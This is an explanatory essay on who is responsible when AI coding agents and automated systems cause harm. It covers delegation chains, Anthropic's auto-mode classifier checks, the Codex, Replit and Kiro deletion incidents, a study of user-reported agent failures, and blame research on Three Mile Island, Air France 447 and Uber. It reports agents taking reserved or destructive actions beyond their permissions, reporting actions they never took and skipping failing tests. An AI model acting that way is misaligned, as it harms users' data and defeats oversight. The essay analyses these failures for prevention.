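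Anthropic, the vendor, also influences automatic approvals, because it wrote the classifier's standard rules, chose what information the classifier receives and made auto mode the default. A developer who deliberately turned auto mode on made more of a choice than one who never noticed it was on. An employer that required or banned the mode may have made that choice for both developers.

If the developer in the invented case was using Claude Code as it worked in November 2026, the approval at 22:10 allowed one deletion and also turned automatic approval back on for whatever the agent did next. The log would show that the developer answered yes after eight seconds, but not whether they knew they had approved both.

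## Passing tasks down a chain of agents

A delegation chain is the path a task takes from a person to an agent and then to other agents or people. Engineers use the term "orchestrator" for an agent that divides the work among subagents. A developer can approve a plan without seeing the instructions their agent then gives to other agents.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up a task, and that it requires clear roles, limits and intent. The Google DeepMind researchers take many of their ideas from studies of human organisations. The paper reports no experiments, so any evidence for its proposals has to come from other work.

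An agent can pass another agent only a task and the permission to do it. The duties stay with people, who may not know that the agents further down the chain exist.

### How an instruction changes on the way

When an orchestrator starts a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that tasks inside a subagent therefore look fully authorised. If the orchestrator decided on its own to delete something, the subagent receives that decision as an order from its user. A program that checks the subagent's actions against the user's request can also mistake the orchestrator's instruction for that request.

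The orchestrator also restates the task, and may leave something out. In the earlier invented case, the developer approved a plan to clean up old customer data. Suppose the plan covered only data belonging to the developer's own team, and the evening continued like this:

| Time | Message | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 21:20 | The developer approves a plan to delete "our team's customer records that are no longer in use". | |
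| 21:50 | The agent tells the subagent to list "all customer records not updated in two years". | "Our team's" has gone, and "no longer in use" has become "not updated". |
| 22:05 | The subagent returns a list of record numbers. | The list leaves out who owns each record. |
| 22:10 | The agent asks the developer to approve a command that deletes the listed records. | The command looks like a step in the approved plan. |

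The developer never saw the 21:50 message that widened the scope. Searching for records that nobody has updated is a sensible way to find old data, but it also finds live records that have not needed changes. The platform team's credentials covered both teams' records, so nothing stopped the wider search.

The loss at 22:05 happened on the way back up the chain. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, describes a subagent that could not open a World Bank page because of the site's policy on automated visitors. The subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another case, a subagent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator replaced the answer with its own guess of 2022. Both kinds of problem were more common with subagents than when one agent did all the work.

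An agent can also interpret its instructions too broadly without passing them on. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as giving them more permission than intended.

### How often limits disappear

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents keep to a user's limits when a task is delegated. They wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, with no attempts to trick the agents. In each task, the agents had to do preparatory work but were not allowed to take certain actions until the user approved them. For example, an agent that had to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it.

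The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to groups of equal agents that could pass work to one another, and to hierarchies in which supervising agents instructed the workers. These are averages for five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight equal agents | 85.7% | 0.6% |
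| One layer of supervision | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two layers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three layers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Hierarchies completed more of the work but exceeded their limits far more often. The number of agents does not explain this, since the group of eight had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy. More than 70% of the lost limits were dropped at the first handoff, however many layers there were. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies mainly give agents more opportunities to break a limit that has already been lost. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool use, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

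OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the user's limit in about 45% of multi-agent runs. Yet all-Sol hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks, because the workers usually avoided those actions anyway. When Sol supervised workers that used the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. All-Nano hierarchies averaged 9.4%, so mixing the models produced a higher rate than using either one throughout. A company that tested the two models separately could have missed the problem.

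Tomašev and colleagues suggest why limits might fail in this way. People who accept someone's authority develop a zone of indifference, a range of orders they carry out without thinking about them. An AI agent that complies with anything that doesn't break a safety rule has a wide zone, so a small misunderstanding can pass through it to every agent below. They propose that agents question a request that seems safe but is ambiguous, or ask a person.

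They also discuss the authority gradient, an aviation term for a difference in rank or ability that hinders communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and leave out something important, and the junior person may be reluctant to object. The mixed team of Sol and Nano fits this description, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether the smaller model noticed a problem and complied anyway.

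All 600 tasks ran in simulated workplaces, and none involved a coding agent. The percentages may therefore not apply to software work, although coding agents also restate tasks for their subagents.

### Checks at delegation and return

In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier can refuse a delegation before the subagent starts, when it can still tell that the task came from the orchestrator and not from the user. After the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case text it read along the way hijacked it. If the classifier finds something suspicious, it passes the results to the orchestrator with a warning. The warning may stop the orchestrator from relying on the results, but it cannot reverse actions the subagent has already taken, such as a deletion.

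The classifier also checks the subagent's actions while it works, but by then it may lack the context to tell whether the user wanted the task, so the check at delegation matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues' results support checking there, because most limits disappeared at the first handoff. But a harmless instruction can still lead to harm. The subagent in the invented case only read and listed records, so both checks might have allowed its actions. Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode don't include separate figures for these checks.

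Xu and colleagues tested a check based on the user's original request. A separate agent turns the request into one rule for each tool, and the system compares every later action with those rules, regardless of what the agents have told one another. This reduced reserved actions with every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved any action the system flagged for user confirmation, so the improvement did not depend on an attentive person. In the invented case, the check would also have needed information about which team owned the records.

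### Narrowing permissions at each step

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. This limits the damage if a subagent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. If the credentials in the invented case had covered only the developer's own team, the deletion would have failed even after the agent lost the words "our team's".

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) found the same idea in several early designs, some with signed credentials, but describes it as a shared intuition, not a settled consensus. Tests so far show that it can interfere with the work. Xu and colleagues tried a version in which each agent could tighten the rules it received for the next agent but never loosen them. This eliminated reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and lowered completion by up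 to 36.3 points. Agents tightened the rules too much because they could not foresee what later work would need.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports a smaller loss of usefulness for a system in which permissions and budgets also shrink along the chain. In one set of simulated attacks, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system makes six checks, including whether a request fits the agent's earlier actions, so the results do not show how much shrinking permissions and budgets contributed.

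A case from July 2026 shows why permissions matter even when nobody has misread an instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a Codex subagent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task. Xu and colleagues present this as an example of authorisation lost in delegation. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), gave a different explanation for a handful of such reports. He said the model had tried to redefine the setting that stores the home directory's location, to use a temporary folder, and had deleted the real directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox or automatic review.

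On that account, the subagent may have had the right instructions and carried them out badly. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI's documentation had described the model taking destructive actions instead of asking the user. Whichever explanation fits Shumer's case, a subagent with access to only one project folder could not have deleted files outside it.

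### Delegation failures that users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which agents carried out delegated work in ways their users did not expect. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drew up a first list of failure categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to look for missing categories and label the whole collection. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups.

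| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It works outside the task or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
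| Social norms | It expresses too much confidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It makes failing tests pass by skipping them | 1.9% |

The category closest to the invented case is unsanctioned delegation, in which an agent starts unnecessary subagents or gives them more authority than the user allowed. It accounts for only 42 of the 6,623 failures, but that count may be a poor measure of how often it happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that how often a failure appeared on Reddit did not predict how many of them had experienced it. Participants rated unsanctioned delegation as severe but hard to notice, and people are unlikely to post about an instruction they never saw.

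Across the 23 categories, participants generally expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. Experience may partly explain this, because people who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less severe and easier to notice.

People who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the agent's instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of their suggestions). This may not help much in a delegation chain, since Xu and colleagues found that agents often drop explicit limits when they restate a task. A permission rule that the software enforces on every agent does not depend on agents restating it.

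### Passing liability along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the agreements between neighbouring agents in the chain. If agent A gives a task to B, B gives part of it to C, and C's work causes a loss, B is still liable to A and seeks compensation from C. This requires a person or company to answer for each agent, or money that the agent has deposited in advance. The proposal would not have helped in the invented case, where the agent and its subagent were parts of the same tool and worked for the same developer.

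A user cannot realistically audit an agent several steps down a long chain. The framework therefore includes liability firebreaks, which are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. Irreversible tasks would need stricter firebreaks.

When an agent's owner accepts liability, the user has someone to claim against and the owner has a reason to supervise the subagents. Having the agent stop to ask for approval is less reliable. In the invented case, the developer received a request before the deletion and approved it in eight seconds, without learning that the scope had changed. This kind of firebreak could make a person liable again without giving them back control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people in a chain merely to absorb liability, or sending them so many requests that they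 approve by habit.

The number of requests a person can handle depends partly on the span of control, a management term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues say designers need to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. They give no number, and expect it to vary with the task.

### When an agent gives work to a person

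An agent in a delegation chain can also pass tasks back to people. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics companies, whose software already assigns tasks to workers and sets their performance targets. They cite research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

Like a subagent, a person who receives work from an agent may see only part of the task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit this by dividing a harmful job into parts that each look innocent. An honest mistake can be just as hard to spot. Suppose the coding agent in the invented case had asked a database administrator to delete the listed records "as part of the approved cleanup". The administrator would have had more control than the developer had on a phone, because the administrator could have looked up who owned the records. But the message would have implied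 that someone with authority had already made the decision.

If the request had included the plan in the developer's own words, the administrator could have noticed that the plan covered only one team's data. They would still have needed time to compare the plan with the request, and an employer that measures administrators by how fast they close requests gives them a reason to skip this check.

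## How blame is assigned after a failure

After an accident, the operator is easy to identify, but investigators may need months to work out who had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator often takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because people who blame the operator can keep treating the machine as sound. Elish thinks this protection can be intentional or unintentional.

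Elish bases the argument on well-known accidents and the news coverage of them. These cases show how operators come to be blamed, but not how often they are blamed unfairly.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The automatic controls shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The backup pumps could not get water through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

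The automation had control until the operators overrode it without knowing what was happening. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

The operators had the authority and the means to stop the pumps, but they lacked the information that would have told them not to. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The president's commission found systemic problems at the plant and called for better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures." According to Elish, the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and chose to keep the reactor running.

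### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft by hand, and the flight computer stopped protecting it against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Another pilot pushed forward on a second stick, but the sticks gave no feedback about each other, so neither pilot knew what the other was doing. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

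The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had full authority and, at first, enough time and height to recover. Their information was confusing, and the two younger pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where they mainly monitored the automation. French investigators found that frozen sensors started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses led to the crash. They also listed training and the aircraft's feedback among the causes. Elish shows that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

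The French courts eventually shifted the blame to Air France and Airbus. In April 2023, a lower court cleared both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been imprudent but found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that an appeal court convicted both in May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each one €225,000, the maximum. According to the aviation publication Airways, the court held that the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training.

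The appeal court went further than the investigators, who had counted the crew's responses among the causes. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the ruling also contradicts the public prosecutors' submissions, and said it would appeal to France's highest court. Whatever the outcome of that appeal, the case shows that blame assigned early can later change, although the pilots were dead and the change took 17 years.

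### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

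| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 3.9 | Came out of a curve, which put Herzberg where an attentive driver would normally look | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Identified an emergency and held back its braking for one second, without an alert | Kept looking down, then looked up at about 1 second |
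| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car in effect left the emergency to Vasquez 1.2 seconds before impact, but gave her no signal then. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The alert came too late for anyone to react.

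But Vasquez was also supposed to be monitoring the road before the alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave this failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. Elish's definition therefore only partly fits, because Vasquez had little control in the last second but could have had much more in the seconds before it.

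The NTSB also criticised Uber heavily. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely looked at camera recordings that could have exposed phone use. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash. Robert Sumwalt, by then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019).

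The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal fault. In 2020, prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) notes that a county prosecutor had already cleared Uber of criminal charges. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

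An obvious objection to Elish is that some operators are simply negligent, as Vasquez was. A more careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and over that many trips some operator was likely to look away at a bad moment. Uber had also removed several of the safeguards that could have made up for such a lapse. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's negligence, although Uber's decisions had made a crash of this kind likely.

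### Why blame settles on the operator

The operator is usually easy to see. Soon after the Tempe crash, American television repeatedly showed footage of the operator, Vasquez, looking down and then gasping. The Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and declined to rule out charges against Vasquez. There was no such footage of Uber's decisions about braking and staffing, and the NTSB did not adopt its full report until 20 months after the crash.

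Operators are often legally in charge as well. A US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, nothing in the machine has officially malfunctioned, so only the pilot is considered to have failed.

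The operator is also usually the last person who could have acted. An engineer's decision may have made an accident likely, but many events come between that decision and the harm. The operator's mistake comes just before the harm, so the connection is easier to see.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, and the technician would then repeat the dose. A *New York Times* headline blamed the overdoses on a "Computer Mistake".

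Elish gives three reasons why the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame. First, the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Second, the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Third, the machine clearly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas in the other cases much of the automation worked as designed and the problems arose from how it and its operators worked together. Moral crumple zones are therefore most likely when an accident attracts immediate attention and the machine has no obvious defect.

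Other road users can be blamed in the same way as operators. In its records of self-driving tests from 2015 to 2017, Google attributed nearly all crashes to human drivers, but many of those drivers had hit Google's car from behind. Elish suggests that the car may have driven more cautiously than people expected. Similarly, of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test fleet before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. This doesn't prove that the automated cars contributed, since rear-end collisions are common in city traffic.

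### Experiments on drivers and automated cars

In five studies, Awad and colleagues tested whether people blame a human more than a machine when the two share control. Participants read about an invented crash that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either could be a person or a machine. In the version closest to the Uber crash, both drivers made a mistake. The main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian, and the second driver did not intervene. Participants then rated each driver on a scale from 0 to 100.

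| Study | Participants in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A short description of a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

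The ratings in the first three studies combine blame with causal responsibility. Participants rated the human higher than the machine in all three, but the difference was smallest, at 2.6 points, in the largest and most representative study. With sampling error, the true difference in that study is probably between 1 and 4 points, and participants still gave the machine about 66 points. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too easy on manufacturers. The 2.6-point difference is weak support for that prediction, and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash involving a distracted driver.

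The first two studies contain more direct evidence of a crumple zone, since the machine received less blame when a person was also in the car. In the first study, when the main driver and the backup were both machines, participants gave the main driver 68 points of blame. When the backup was a person, the machine driving received 57 points for the same actions. In the second study, a machine driving alone received 76 points, compared with 60 when a person was supposed to be monitoring it.

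The studies do not support the idea that acting last attracts blame. If it did, second drivers should have received more blame than main drivers. In four of the five studies, the blame given to the two drivers differed by less than 2 points, and in the fifth, the second driver received 6.8 points less. Acting last could still attract blame after real accidents, where news coverage may dwell on the final seconds.

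Both drivers in these stories could have prevented the death, so Awad and colleagues did not test whether people blame someone who had no real chance to do so. Niek Beckers and colleagues tested this in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash. This is closer to Elish's claim, because the participants did not simply overestimate how much control the driver had.

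### How responsible overseers feel

People who oversee a machine may judge their own responsibility differently from how others judge it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system could block actions as unsafe, and it left one, two, four or six available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

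Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so a single real alternative was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Participants with one action also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI had left them only the correct action.

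They could still reject that action, but did so in only about 3% of their decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency. Refusing a coding agent's permission prompt is a more meaningful choice if the agent can safely stop.

It is less clear how the restrictions affected how much participants blamed the AI. Faas and colleagues report no change in their abstract, but their results include a significant difference between the group with one available action and the group with six. The participants were not trained drone operators, and nobody suffered real harm. The experiment also measured only how participants felt, and a court or an employer might still blame an overseer who had just one option.

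### When the machine takes the blame

People still blame the machine more than the person when only the machine makes a mistake. Awad and colleagues also described crashes in which the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants in the first study gave the driver who made the mistake about 64 points more blame than the other, with no reliable difference between people and machines. A car that overrides a competent driver and kills someone may therefore attract most of the blame.

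*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers across different situations. Mistakes in simple situations also attracted more blame than mistakes in new or complex ones. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and more leniently when they can blame a person sharing the car, which would explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier studies.

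Operators can be blamed for a machine's failure, but people can also escape responsibility when the machine is blamed. Some US judges use statistical risk scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial. Awad and colleagues cite a case in which attention focused on the algorithm instead of the judge, and mention suspicions that judges rely on the scores to reduce their own responsibility. In the Therac-25 case, calling the overdoses a "computer mistake" was fair to the technicians but did not identify which of the programmers and executives should have prevented them.

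People can blame a machine and still blame its makers. In Awad and colleagues' studies, participants gave similar ratings to the car and to the company behind it, so some may have had the company in mind when they blamed the car. An organisation that only uses a machine someone else made can escape blame more easily, because it can point to the product and avoid questions about why it chose that product or how it set it up.

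### Disputes over coding agents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin had chosen to use the agent and given it instructions, but the company accepted that its product should have prevented the deletion whatever the user did.

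Amazon, by contrast, blamed user error, not AI, for an interruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that a system used by customers had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. In its reply, Amazon said the user error was misconfigured access controls.

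Too much access may well have been the main cause, but "user error" could mean an error by the engineer who ran the agent or by whoever gave that engineer more access than the work required. In the invented case of the deleted customer records, these would be the developer and the platform team. The engineer is easier to identify, but whoever set the permissions may have had a better chance to prevent the harm. Amazon also made the tool and employed the people using it, so blaming the user protected its product but kept responsibility within the company.

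The changes a company makes after a failure can help settle a dispute over blame. Replit separated its databases, and Amazon began requiring a second person's review before engineers could access live systems. Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and allowed Volvo's braking system to work alongside its own software. Such changes identify something that the company, and not the operator, had the power to change, though they do not prove that the company was negligent before.

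## Calculating shares of responsibility

When an engineer runs a coding agent and another team has given it too much access, the engineer and the team both contribute to any damage, and people may argue about who contributed more. Several researchers have proposed formulas to settle such arguments. The formulas mostly measure causal responsibility, so someone still has to decide whether a contribution deserves blame.

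### Counting the changes that would make someone decisive

Under the ordinary but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so the test finds that no voter caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by counting how much else would have had to change before one vote decided the election. A party that helped cause an outcome has a degree of responsibility of

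1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that party decisive. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before a sixth could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's voters is already decisive and scores 1.

Suppose two reviewers approve a harmful change to a program, and the rules require only one approval. Either reviewer would have been decisive if the other had refused, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. If the rules had required both approvals, either reviewer could have stopped the change alone, and each would score 1. The scores add up to 1 under the first rule and 2 under the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

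In the invented case of the deleted customer records, at least four parties were decisive, assuming the agent would have stopped if the developer had refused.

| Party | Contribution | What would have prevented the deletion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform team | Granted credentials that covered both teams' records | Covering only the developer's team | 1 |
| Coding agent | Dropped the words "our team's" at 21:50 | Keeping the words | 1 |
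| Subagent | Listed the other team's records | Leaving them out | 1 |
| Developer | Approved the command at 22:10 | Refusing | 1 |

The formula cannot rank the four, and it treats the two pieces of software the same way as the people. It is more useful for prevention, because each score of 1 marks a place where a single change would have prevented the outcome.

The score also depends on how the analyst models the event. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A model that records only who threw gives each child a score of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit, Suzy scores 1 and Billy scores 0. But Suzy's score returns to 1/2 if the analyst excludes situations in which Billy's accurate throw misses.

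The developer's score has the same ambiguity, because the agent might still have deleted the records by another route after a refusal. The developer scores 1 if the analyst may assume that the agent takes no other route, and 1/2 if preventing the agent from taking one counts as a further change.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since this affects which causes people recognise. The refinement could work against the developer. An analyst who considered broad credentials normal and an eight-second approval abnormal might count only the approval as a cause, which would put the blame back on the person nearest the failure.

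### Adding what each party knew

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes knowledge into account. It is a party's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations that the party considered possible before acting:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

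Suppose the developer thought there was a 2% chance that the command would delete live records. The developer's degree of blame is that probability multiplied by their degree of responsibility, or 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. A careful developer might have wondered why the program had already blocked the agent three times, and put the chance at 30%. If we use the probability the developer should have assigned, their degree of blame is 0.3. The platform team, which granted the credentials months earlier, also has a degree of responsibility of 1, but its degree of blame might be far lower on both measures.

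Choosing which beliefs to use can therefore matter more than the formula. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if the doctor should have known the risk and checked. They note that different legal theories have used what people believed before acting, what they should have believed, and what they believed afterwards.

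The definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral judgement also requires comparing the alternatives.

### What a person adds to a machine's decisions

A designer who has to decide whether to put a person in charge of a machine needs to know how much that person will contribute on average, before anything has happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that 1/(k + 1) is unsuitable for this because it applies to one known set of actions. Their own measure uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a result in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has 0. They define a person's responsibility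 as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the action taken and Y is everything the machine sensed, concluded and selected. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y.

For example, suppose a machine recommends running half of all proposed actions and stopping the other half. A person who always follows the recommendation scores 0, despite having the final say. If the person overrides one in ten recommendations of each kind, 0.47 of the original 1 bit remains, so the score is 47%. Someone who overrode recommendations at random would score the same as someone who caught real mistakes. A high score therefore shows that the person affected the results, but not that they improved them.

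Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon whose operator can always overrule it. The operator and the weapon each distinguish targets from objects that resemble them. If the weapon is more than twice as good at this as the operator, a rational operator mostly follows it, and the operator's score falls below 20%. The score rises if the operator and the weapon's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, because the operator then has a reason to rely less on the weapon.

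The model gives the operator the same score whether the weapon needs their approval to fire (level 5 on the ten-level autonomy scale) or fires unless they veto it (level 6), because it doesn't include time. This is a serious omission for handovers, since an operator with two seconds to veto a shot may have almost no control.

### Predicted, actual and perceived contributions

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, although good and defective items overlapped in length. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. Half the students had an easier version of the task, and everyone worked with both a weaker and a stronger machine.

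| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was furthest off for students who were much worse at the task than their machine. They should have left nearly everything to it, but they overestimated their own ability and did worse than if they had just copied the light. In a second experiment, 30 other students in the same position contributed 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. An organisation that used this measure as a target for human involvement could therefore reward people for overruling a more accurate machine.

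The students also rated how much they had contributed. Average ratings rose and fell with measured contribution across the six experimental conditions, but they depended most on how good the students thought the machine was. Low-ability students rated their contribution with the stronger machine at 2.5 out of 7, but gave 4.3 to the statement that a person using it "remains responsible for the classification process". People may use the two scales differently, but the difference suggests that the students did not equate responsibility with contribution.

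### Measuring a single decision

Entropy is an average, so it cannot be calculated from one event. For a single decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. One is the person's share of the information behind the decision:

D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, own)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability estimates are. The formula compares the estimate a rational person would reach using all the information with the estimates they would reach using only the machine's information and using only their own.

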